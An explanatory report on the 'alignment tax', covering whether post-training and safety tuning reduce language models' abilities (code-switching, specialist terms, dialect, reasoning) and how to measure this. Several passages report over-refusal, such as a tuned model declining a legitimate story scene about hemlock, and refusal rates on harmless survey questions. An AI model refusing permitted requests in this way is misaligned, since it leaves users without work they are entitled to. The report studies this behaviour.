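# The alignment tax on language use: whether safety and instruction tuning suppress code-switching, specialist terms and natural style in language models

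## What is the alignment tax, and which kinds of training are said to cause it?

The alignment tax is the ability a language model loses when its developers train it to follow instructions, please users or refuse harmful requests. Researchers first looked for it with standard tests of reading, reasoning and translation. Few standard tests cover a model's ability to mix two languages in a sentence as bilingual speakers do, use a profession's own terms, or write in a regional dialect, so training might weaken any of these abilities without anyone noticing.

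### From base model to assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, which developers train on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. It picks up grammar, facts and styles from many languages, but it continues a prompt and doesn't reliably answer it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, OpenAI's base model GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments in French instead of a story. That is a reasonable continuation, because writing assignments on the web often appear in lists.

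Post-training is everything that developers do to the model afterwards. It usually begins with instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), in which people write example requests with good answers and the model trains on those pairs. For the frog request, somebody writes a story about the frog. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for this kind of work and used about 13,000 prompts, a tiny amount compared with GPT-3's original training text. After training on enough pairs, the model is likely to continue a request for a story with a story.

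In the next stage, preference tuning, the model writes several frog stories and a contractor ranks them, between four and nine at a time in the OpenAI work. The raters' taste, rather than a written description, determines what counts as a good frog story. The developers use many such rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a story, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring stories more likely, with a penalty for straying far from the instruction-tuned version. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the ranked pairs without a separate reward model. The finished model, InstructGPT, did answer the French request with a story in French, in which the frog jumps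 into a time machine and lands in the past.

Safety tuning teaches a model to refuse or soften harmful content. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. To be harmless, the assistant should politely refuse to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. Developers can teach this with the same tools as before, by adding harmful requests to the examples and making refusals the preferred answers. The model should still write the frog story, even if the user asks for a scene in which the frog visits Socrates in prison and watches the jailer mix the hemlock. A badly tuned model declines to write that scene, a mistake called over-refusal, because the mention of poison makes the request resemble those that its training paired with refusals.

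InstructGPT had no stage of training to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and in most cases the model followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. Training to refuse is therefore unlikely to explain any losses in InstructGPT. People often use "safety training" to mean all of post-training, but a loss that appears after instruction tuning is a different finding from one that appears only after a model learns to refuse.

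The people and prompts used in training matter too. Over 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, and the contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another's rankings about 73% of the time. The model often replied in English to instructions in other languages, which shows that post-training determines aspects of language use that its designers hadn't set out to address. It doesn't show a loss of ability, since GPT-3 rarely followed instructions in other languages at all without careful prompting.

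### From extra cost to lost performance

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano at the EA Global conference in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", where alignment means that the AI is robustly trying to do what its user wants. This definition is not limited to lower test scores. According to the entry, Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an advanced AI takes longer to build if it has to be aligned with human purposes, because the work needs extra code and testing and rules out some of the fastest routes.

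A reader's summary in *AI alignment landscape*, the post where Christiano published the slides, defines the tax as the extra technical cost of safety. LessWrong's *alignment tax* page describes two extremes. With no tax, a system loses nothing by being aligned. With the maximum tax, an aligned system has no useful performance left, so anyone who wants the benefits of AI must deploy an unaligned one. Christiano saw two ways to deal with a tax between these extremes, which were to get developers to accept it or to do research that reduces it.

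Jan Leike, one of the two team leads on InstructGPT, later divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in some ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax consists of researchers' time, computing and payments to human raters. For InstructGPT, Leike guessed that this was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the time between finishing a base model and having a sufficiently aligned one, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and about three by the time of the post.

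Only the performance tax concerns what a model can do, and most technical papers now mean that one. Askell and colleagues already used "tax" for the worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it to drops that they saw on several public tests. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes it as a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D)$$

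Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the base model, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the same model after safety training, $D$ is a set of test items and $\Phi$ is the score on them. A positive result means that safety training lowered the score, and a negative result means that it raised the score. The result depends on which items are in $D$. If none of them calls for a sentence that mixes languages, a model could lose that ability entirely and the formula would still give zero.

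The broader sense is still in use. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures the "safety tax" of a technique both by how complicated the technique is to implement and by how much it reduces the model's capabilities.

The size of the tax mattered mostly because a large one could tempt developers to use less aligned models. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme case. AI systems at the level of 2010 cannot cause a catastrophe, but building only those would not work as a safety plan because so many people would gain by ignoring it. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a tax would push people towards models that are more capable but unaligned. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who use a model through an API can easily switch supplier. Leike's example was OpenAI's image generator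 DALL·E 2, which launched with conservative safety measures that interfered with some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer and spread more widely. As Leike conceded, the products also differed in other ways, so this is only a correlation.

The alignment tax can also be negative, meaning that alignment training improves the model. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

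The incentive argument is weaker for language because it depends on customers noticing that something is missing. A company that sells mostly to English speakers may feel little pressure to fix stilted engineering prose that mixes Chinese and English, so the alignment tax on that kind of writing could plausibly stay larger than anyone would accept on a coding test.

### Lost, suppressed or refused

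Suppose a base model wrote natural technical prose in Chinese with English terms in it, but after post-training it writes everything in Chinese. The model may have lost the ability to mix the languages, in which case no reasonable prompt, set of examples or format will bring it back. Or post-training may have only suppressed the ability. If so, two sample sentences in the mixed style, or a plain request for it, are enough to restore it. A refusal is different from both, because the model doesn't answer and the user can't tell how it would have written.

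Researchers disagree about which of these to call a tax. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term only for knowledge that tuning has suppressed. It classes erased knowledge as "catastrophic forgetting", the general term for a neural network losing something it had learned as it learns something new. To identify a tax, the guide suggests trying careful prompting or a few worked examples and checking whether the ability returns, which seems sound. The guide also infers forgetting when the base model succeeds at a task and the tuned model fails completely. This test is weaker, because a refusal or strong suppression would produce the same pattern.

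*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* counts any drop in the score as tax, so it doesn't distinguish suppressed abilities from lost ones. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* also defines the tax broadly and includes refusals of legitimate requests. Leike prefers to measure it by the extra computing a tuned model needs to match the old score. If the model always needs two attempts where the base model needed one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30% (the post says 40%, an error pointed out by a commenter on the LessWrong copy). This measure can put a number on a suppressed ability that returns with more attempts, but not on a lost ability, which no number of attempts will recover.

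In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models questions from opinion surveys in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries. They defined the "safety tax" as the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones, a tax of 11.5 percentage points. This calculation doesn't use base models, so the "safety tax" is a different quantity from the other paper's $\Delta_{\text{tax}}$.

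The same study has some of the more direct evidence that a model can keep an ability it refuses to use. When a model refuses a sensitive question, it still assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and these matched the real survey results slightly better than the answers that models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9.3% after instruction tuning to 18.6% after preference tuning and 35.7% after a last round of reinforcement learning, while the accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.599 to 0.667. This looks like suppression, but the evidence is narrow. It rests on 29 sensitive questions, and the accuracy gap did not appear in the questions added when Zahraei and colleagues widened the set to 222. Picking a number on a survey scale is also a very different task from writing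 a paragraph in dialect.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, is similarly cautious. In the models researchers have examined, some kinds of post-training seem to change refusals and manner of response more readily than knowledge and reasoning, but this doesn't prove that they change only style. Even a change only in style would matter to someone interested in dialect or mixed language, because style is much of what might be lost.

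Much of the disagreement over the word "tax" comes from the different purposes people use it for. An engineer repairing a model needs to know whether a better prompt will fix the problem or whether the model needs retraining, but a user who never finds the right prompt is equally badly off either way. It seems fairest to count all three as a tax when the request was legitimate, and to state each time which one the evidence supports. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb is not a tax, because the developer intended the model to refuse.

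### The language abilities at issue

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages within one conversation or sentence. Some linguists call it code-mixing, and Mazumder and Anil (2026), in *A Two-Way Street*, a survey of computational work on the subject, treat the two words as names for one thing. They describe it as common among multilingual speakers, on social media, in messaging and in everyday talk. A Chinese engineer might write to a colleague:

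> 我们先对这个 transformer 做 fine-tuning，再看它的 logits。

In English, the sentence means "First we'll do fine-tuning on this transformer, then look at its logits." (A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, and logits are the raw scores it computes before they become probabilities.) The original contains three English terms, but its grammar is Chinese throughout. It uses Chinese word order, "this" comes with the classifier 个 that Chinese requires, and the verb 做 ("do") makes the noun "fine-tuning" into an action. The language that supplies the grammar is called the matrix language, a term from the linguist Carol Myers-Scotton. Yang, Wang and Luo (2026) use it in *ChiEngMixBench* to describe how Chinese programmers and AI researchers write about their work.

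Spanish and English mix in the same fashion. *CodeMixBench* (2025), a test of how well models write program code from mixed-language instructions, includes the pair because such mixing is widespread in Latin America and the United States. An office worker might say:

> Tengo que mandar el report antes del deadline.

"I have to send the report before the deadline." Spanish is the matrix language here. It supplies the verbs, the word order and the masculine articles for "report" and "deadline", which have no gender in English.

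Specialist terms raise a related problem within a single language. A cardiologist writes "myocardial infarction" in a case report and may say "heart attack" to the patient. Both terms are correct, but each would be out of place in the other setting. Linguists call a variety of language suited to a situation a register. A contract and a text message differ in register even when the same lawyer writes both. A dialect is a variety used in a region or by a social group, and it has its own grammar. "The car needs washed" is ordinary English in Scotland and parts of Pennsylvania but a mistake in standard English. A model can be factually accurate and still use the wrong term, register or dialect.

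For example, a model could put the engineer's whole sentence into fluent, grammatical Chinese, but Yang and colleagues point out that such an answer can still depart from the way the community writes. It can also cause practical problems. 变换器, a Chinese rendering of "transformer", is also the ordinary word for an electrical converter, and a reader who wants to look the term up in code or documentation has to turn it back into English first. Inserting English words at random would be just as wrong, since the convention covers particular terms. The convention also doesn't hold for everybody. The Chinese word might well be the right choice for a school textbook, and Yang and colleagues don't assume that what they observe in computing extends to other fields.

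Researchers have worried about this sort of side effect since soon after the first assistants appeared. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that making models less toxic can make them worse at modelling text from under-represented groups, because markers of those groups' language occur together with markers of abuse in the training data. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary post-training does something similar to bilingual, professional and dialect writing. If a tuned model avoids a form of language that its users would expect, the training may have destroyed, suppressed or blocked the ability, or the base model may never have had it.

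## How can a loss of language ability be measured?

The formula in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* subtracts the tuned model's score on some test items from the base model's score. It leaves open how the tester prompts the two models, and the prompt can change a score by more than the training did. A fuller definition gives each model the elicitation that suits it best:

$$\text{tax}(D) = \max_{e}\,\Phi(\theta_{\text{base}}, e; D) - \max_{e}\,\Phi(\theta_{\text{tuned}}, e; D)$$

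The symbol $e$ stands for a way of bringing out the ability, such as a prompt, worked examples or a format. The prompts can differ between the two models, but the test items and scoring must be the same.

The size of a measured loss can depend heavily on whether the prompt includes worked examples. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, gave models 20 attempts at each school maths problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Without worked examples, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 91% of the problems and the tuned version solved about 33 points fewer. With eight worked examples, the scores were 95.4% and 91.5%, a gap of about 4 points. The remaining gap of roughly 29 points seems to reflect an ability that the tuned model still had but didn't show without examples.

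Comparing default behaviour gives a different answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model writes natural Chinese-English technical prose on 70% of items after seeing two sample sentences. The tuned model does so on 68% of items with the same samples, but on only 15% when a user simply asks a question. The tax is 2 points under best elicitation and 55 points when measured against the tuned model's default. The 53-point gap between the tuned model's best and its default measures suppression, and is the easiest comparison to run because it doesn't need the base model.

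Nobody tries every prompt, so the best score found is only a lower bound on what a model can do. If a tester spends far more time on prompts for the base model than for the tuned one, the comparison can show a tax that doesn't exist. It also helps to choose the prompts on items outside the test set, because a prompt picked for its high score on the test items may have scored well partly by luck.

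### Measuring which sentence is more probable

A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so a tester can check which of two versions of a sentence gets the higher probability. This kind of test suits base models because it doesn't require them to follow instructions.

*Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* (Sterner and Teufel, 2025) pairs sentences that bilinguals really wrote or said with versions in which software has slightly moved the switch between languages. In the German-English tweet "And I said maybe etwas leiser singen, sonst ruf ich die Polizei" (maybe sing a bit more quietly, or I'll call the police), the software changed "etwas" to "a little". The study used up to 1,000 pairs for each of 11 language combinations. German-English bilinguals picked the real sentence 76 to 85% of the time. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters gave the real sentence the higher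 probability in 74.8% of pairs, and smaller Llama models did so in 63 to 73%. Guessing would score 50%.

Sterner and Teufel tested only base models, so their results don't measure the alignment tax, but the same pairs would work on tuned models. The pairs are somewhat noisy. In a check of 100 German-English pairs, 84 were genuine code-switching with a clear meaning, and in about a quarter of those, a processing error revealed which sentence had been altered.

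Longer sentences have lower probabilities, because every additional word multiplies in another number below one. Many researchers therefore average over the length:

$$\ell(s) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The $x_i$ are tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes, and $L$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. This length-normalised log-likelihood depends on how the model's tokeniser splits the text, which makes the two versions harder to compare when they use different languages.

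Suppose two versions of a Chinese sentence share their first eight tokens, whose log-probabilities add up to −16, and differ only in the technical term at the end. The English term is a single token with a log-probability of −5. The Chinese term is three tokens with log-probabilities of −4, −0.5 and −0.5, since the first is hard to predict and the other two are easy. Both sentences total −21, so they are equally probable. But the average per token is −21/9 = −2.33 for the version with the English term and −21/11 = −1.91 for the version with the Chinese term, so the Chinese version scores higher on average.

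Now suppose that tuning lowers the log-probability of the shared opening to −24 and changes nothing about the terms. The gap between the averages grows from 0.42 to 0.59, which could be misread as evidence that tuning made the model less likely to use English terms.

Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them avoids this error because the shared opening cancels, but it tends to penalise whichever version has more tokens. Sterner and Teufel used the sum, citing earlier evidence that dividing by the token count doesn't work well as a correction. Yang and colleagues used the average for their Chinese-English pairs and warned that it doesn't remove all tokenisation effects. Reporting both seems sensible, and a conclusion that holds under only one is weak.

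A bigger reason for caution is that the probabilities a model assigns to text may not reflect how it behaves. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, turned multiple-choice questions into sets of statements and checked whether the true statement was the most probable. They also asked the models the questions directly. Across 95 models and ten datasets, instruction tuning barely affected the ranking of statements but greatly improved the answers to direct questions. If code-switching works the same way, a likelihood test could find no change in a model whose writing has changed a lot. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) reports a related problem with economics text, where average likelihood ranked base models much as a separate benchmark did but was unreliable for chat models.

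### Measuring what the model writes

The alternative is to have the model write something and score the text. For code-switching, *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (2021) describes the Code-Mixing Index as the most popular measure. Das and Gambäck introduced it in 2014:

$$\text{CMI} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\max_i w_i}{n - u}\right)$$

The number of words in language $i$ is $w_i$, so the top of the fraction is the count for the most common language. The text has $n$ tokens, of which $u$ belong to no particular language. A text in one language scores 0, as does a text with nothing but neutral tokens. Take this sentence, with spaces added between the words:

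> 我们 用 PyTorch 重新 训练 了 这个 transformer 的 decoder

The sentence means "We retrained this transformer's decoder with PyTorch." Seven of the ten tokens are Chinese, two are English, and PyTorch, the name of a software library, is neutral. The index excludes the neutral token, so it is 100 × (1 − 7/9) = 22.2.

This number depends on small choices about how to count. If each Chinese character counts as a token, rather than each word, there are 11 Chinese tokens and the index drops to 15.4. *MUTANT* (2023), a Hindi-English dataset, treats abbreviations, names and hashtags as neutral. Under that rule, 用 GPU 跑 LLM ("run an LLM on a GPU") scores 0, although it is the kind of mixing this report is about.

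The index also ignores word order. The PyTorch sentence still scores 22.2 if its ten words are shuffled into nonsense. *Complexity Metric for Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2017) criticised the index for counting only the fraction of switched words and not the number of switches. Later versions also count the switches, but they aren't on the same scale. The version in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* by Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) adds the number of switches to the number of words outside the main language and divides by the total number of words. The PyTorch sentence has three switches and three words outside the main language, so it scores (3 + 3)/10 = 0.60.

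None of these versions measures whether the mixing is natural. Winata and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rewrite English quiz questions as mixed-language text under four instructions. Native speakers then rated samples for naturalness from 1 to 5. The Hindi ratings below are for text in Hindi's own script.

| Instruction | Chinese-English index | Chinese-English naturalness | Hindi-English index | Hindi-English naturalness |
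| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep English grammar | 0.60 | 3.08 | 0.35 | 4.38 |
| Switch at random | 0.58 | 3.46 | 0.45 | 4.74 |
| Switch naturally | 0.53 | 3.53 | 0.55 | 4.76 |
| Keep Chinese or Hindi grammar | 0.32 | 4.49 | 0.54 | 4.93 |

Raters found the most mixed text the least natural in Chinese, but the least mixed text the least natural in Hindi. In both cases, they preferred sentences with Chinese or Hindi as the matrix language. So if a model's index falls after tuning, its code-switching might have become worse or better. Finding out which requires comparing the output with what bilinguals write, or asking bilinguals to judge it.

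### Confounds

Comparisons between base and tuned models often change something besides the training. One common difference is the chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Testers usually apply it to tuned models and give base models plain text. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) did this when it compared the variety of outputs from four stages of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

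*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) isolated the template's effect by giving the same tuned models the same instructions with and without it, then measuring how much the outputs differed from one another in meaning. On one story-writing task, Llama 3 8B scored 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. The weights were identical, so the model could still write more varied stories. Tuning had taught it to write less varied ones when the template was present. This is suppression, but a tester who compared a plain-text base model with a templated assistant could easily have reported it as a loss.

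Researchers disagree about whether it is fairer to test tuned models with or without their templates. *LLM DNA* (2025) argues for leaving the template out, so that both models use the same interface. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used one plain format for its main comparison but acknowledged that this might handicap tuned models, so it ran 21 of them again with their own templates. It is hard to predict which format helps. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding the template lowered accuracy on maths problems for all six models. The safest approach is to run tuned models both ways and report both results. Other formats are also worth trying. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, ran its tuned models once in an ordinary chat and once with the start of the answer already filled in.

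The language of the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, may affect the language of a model's replies. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) used English system prompts for Spanish lessons and suggested that this might be why Llama and Gemma sometimes produced English. It can't explain why Qwen sometimes produced Chinese. The effect on ordinary accuracy seems small, since *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) found English system prompts only slightly worse than prompts in the language of the question. But a test of code-switching counts English words, so even a mild pull towards English could affect the result. The pull may also be stronger in a tuned model, which has been trained to follow system prompts, and then it won't cancel out when that model is compared with an untuned one.

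Base models have the opposite problem. They often continue the prompt instead of answering it. Given a Chinese question about neural networks, a base model may write five more questions, just as GPT-3 continued the request for a frog story. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, 28 of the 32 base-model outputs continued the prompt similarly. Scores for those outputs describe how the model writes exam questions or web pages, and are weak evidence of how it would write an answer.

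Worked examples usually fix this, but they introduce a choice between few-shot testing (with examples) and zero-shot testing (without). In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three examples raised the accuracy of the base model Gemma 2 9B by 20 to 54 points. Even then, at most 22% of its answers used the numbered steps that the tuned version produced reliably. In tests of code-switching, an example written in the mixed style also shows the model what to do. If the examples contain "transformer" and "logits", a model can score well by copying them. The examples should therefore use different terms from the test items, and evaluators should report a zero-shot result alongside the few-shot one.

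An alignment tax can appear by chance in a small sample. If a model succeeds on half of 32 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 for 1,000 questions. Running many tests can also produce false positives, since on average one in 20 comparisons will reach the usual threshold of significance when there is no real difference. Adding questions can't correct for an unlucky training run. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), a study of preference tuning in 7-billion-parameter models, concluded that results from a single random seed aren't enough, because the variation between runs can differ enormously from one setting to another.

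Finally, the two models may differ in more than their tuning. Yang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B for their likelihood test and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for their writing test, so any difference could come from the newer version, the tuning or the change of test. The method of generating and marking answers also has to match. Munjal and colleagues had their base models branch into different first words but sampled repeatedly at random from their tuned models, so the 4-point gap in the maths example could partly reflect the difference in method. On a harder set of maths problems, they found that the base version of Qwen3 14B beat the tuned version by 10.8 points with one automatic marker, but by only 0.8 with another that was better at reading mathematical notation.

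### Stronger designs

The most convincing experiment would be to train the same base model on two datasets that differ only in the data under suspicion. To test safety tuning, one dataset would include refusals of harmful requests, and the other would replace them with the same number of harmless exchanges in the same languages. Researchers would train on each dataset with the same settings and several random seeds. If only the models trained on refusals got worse at code-switching, the refusals would be the most likely cause. Open training code makes such experiments practical. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used the public OLMo 2 scripts to post-train a treated model and a control, although it studied whether one can detect which documents a model has trained on.

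Testing the checkpoints that open projects publish after each stage of training is cheaper. OLMo and Tülu, a post-training recipe from the same institute, are both useful for this. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One line of models, Think, was trained on the written-out reasoning of two other models. It lost 62% of the base model's diversity at instruction tuning and another 4% at preference tuning. The Instruct line, trained on data from more varied sources, lost 38% and then 23%. The effect of each stage in one line therefore can't be inferred from the other.

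Instruct's training started from the instruction-tuned Think model, not the base model, so its 38% is the loss that remained after some recovery. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled every model at the same level of randomness, which was lower than the level recommended for the base model. This made the conditions equal, but they weren't the best conditions for the base model. A loss of diversity also isn't always a loss of ability. When they looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the loss of diversity remained on one coding test, so most of it came from producing fewer wrong answers, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

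Comparing checkpoints from each stage of training can show when a change happened but not why, because each stage brings new data, a new training objective and more training at once. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes this point about its own OLMo 2 results, in which failures to recall information from the prompt fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after instruction tuning and then hardly changed. With only the first and last checkpoints, this improvement could only have been attributed to post-training as a whole.

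The base and tuned models answer the same items, so the statistics should compare their answers item by item. Suppose the base model gets 120 of 200 items right and the tuned model gets 105. Treating these as unrelated samples gives a difference of 7.5 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 17, which is compatible with no tax. Suppose also that only the base model was right on 25 items, only the tuned model was right on 10, and both were right or both were wrong on the other 165. The paired interval then runs from about 2 to 13 points, which excludes zero. McNemar's test also uses paired answers, and *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) used it to compare the base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions of OLMo 2 on advice-giving.

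A single pair of models still gives only one point on the trade-off between language ability and safety. One training method might reduce code-switching ability by 2 points and leave the model complying with 20% of harmful requests, while another reduces it by 5 points and gets compliance down to 1%. Calling the first method's tax smaller would be misleading, because the two models aren't equally safe. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with this by defining the tax as the capability lost in reaching a fixed safety target.

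Another way is to save the model at several strengths of training and plot safety against ability. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) did this with six checkpoints from instruction tuning and six from preference tuning of a Qwen model, though its "tax" refers to side effects on the model's other values, not on language. For each method, it then drew a line through the checkpoints that no other checkpoint from that method beat on both measures. If the vertical axis showed language ability, a method whose line was always higher than another's would preserve more of that ability at every level of safety both could reach. If the lines crossed, the better method would depend on how much safety the developer wanted.

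Such a curve needs closely spaced points and repeated runs. *The Viscosity of Logic* varied the strength of preference tuning in small steps and found that the order of training mattered. Models that had been tuned too strongly did not regain their lost abilities when the strength was reduced.

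## Do aligned models lose ability on standard tests?

Some aligned models lose ability on standard tests, but others don't. Researchers have measured results ranging from the loss of most of a model's score on competition maths to clear gains in science and coding. The result depends heavily on what the developers trained the model on and how they trained it.

### Early measurements

In 2021, Askell and colleagues looked for an alignment tax in models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, without using reinforcement learning. They placed 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in total, before each test question. They also tried context distillation, which trains a model to reproduce, without the conversations, the predictions it made with them.

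On two sets of Python problems, the conversations lowered the smaller models' scores, perhaps by confusing the models, but raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, both methods slightly lowered scores at every model size. This drop is hard to interpret because changing the format of the questions moved the scores much more than the conversations did. Askell and colleagues also warned that more intensive alignment methods might reduce performance more.

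At OpenAI, they did. Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 before and after the training that produced InstructGPT. These are the scores of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After instruction tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD: questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 |
| DROP: passage questions that need counting or arithmetic | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 |
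| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 |

The last column is for a version trained without OpenAI's remedy. The remedy was to mix in some of the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on, and it undid much of the damage. The columns separate the two stages only roughly, because the reinforcement learning started from a slightly different instruction-tuned model.

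Some of these losses look like suppression. Instruction tuning seemed to cut the DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8 without worked examples, but there was no loss with them. But after reinforcement learning, the translation score was 14.8 points below GPT-3's without examples and 13.4 points below with 15 examples, so the examples recovered only 1.4 points.

The scoring may exaggerate the losses. SQuAD and DROP use F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a short reference answer. If the reference answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "The second most people were in the 25 to 44 age group", three of its twelve words match, and the F1 score is 0.4 out of 1 if every word counts. An assistant that has learned to answer in full sentences could therefore lose points without understanding any less. BLEU, the translation measure, also rewards overlap with a reference text,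 so it can penalise a free but correct translation.

Other scores improved. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 75% in one format.

The InstructGPT results also don't fit the idea that the tax disappears in large models. On all four tests in the table, the 175-billion-parameter model lost more points than either smaller model. In translation, for example, the loss was 9.7 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 5.5 at 6 billion and 13.4 at 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each size, so size may not be the only reason for the differences.

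Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF improved their larger models on almost all language tests and didn't interfere with training for Python coding or summarisation. Unlike InstructGPT's training, theirs aimed at harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so teaching a model to be harmless doesn't have to lower its scores. Anthropic and OpenAI used different base models, data and raters, and any of these could explain why only OpenAI saw large losses. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found that RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that merging models reduced the damage.

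None of these comparisons tested refusals separately, but Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) tried to in *The Poison of Alignment*. They tuned Llama 2 7B on chats from their app, GoatChat, combined with a public dataset. Then they started again from the same model and tuned it on the same data without the "aligned" answers, meaning those in which the assistant was reluctant to give the user what they asked for.

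| Test | Untuned Llama 2 | Tuned with aligned answers | Tuned without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 45.9 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| BBH: varied hard reasoning tasks | 32.0 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| HumanEval: Python problems | 14.0 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| DROP | 31.6 | 22.6 | 28.1 |

Bekbayev and colleagues concluded that alignment lowers reasoning scores by 4 to 33%. Those percentages are relative, and the 33% is a difference of only five problems out of 164 on HumanEval, between solving 15 and solving 20. The untuned model solved 23, so tuning lowered the coding score even without the refusals.

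Removing the aligned answers also removed about a third of the data, so the two training sets differed in size as well as content. The paper gives no safety scores, so it is unclear how much safety the model gained for the points it lost. The result is reasonable evidence that evasive answers make poor training data for a small model, but weak evidence about how much refusal training generally lowers test scores.

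### The safety tax on reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of safety tuning after this reasoning training. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, and trained it for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals.

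The two datasets tested were DirectRefusal, where every refusal follows the same short piece of reasoning, and SafeChain, where the refusals follow long reasoning written by another model. The table shows accuracy on competition maths problems (AIME and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), along with the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
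| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe, but lowered its average accuracy from 63.4% to 32.5%, well below the 40.8% that Qwen scored before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the requests. The tradeoff was worse for LIMO, another reasoning model built from the same Qwen model. SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by 8 points, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

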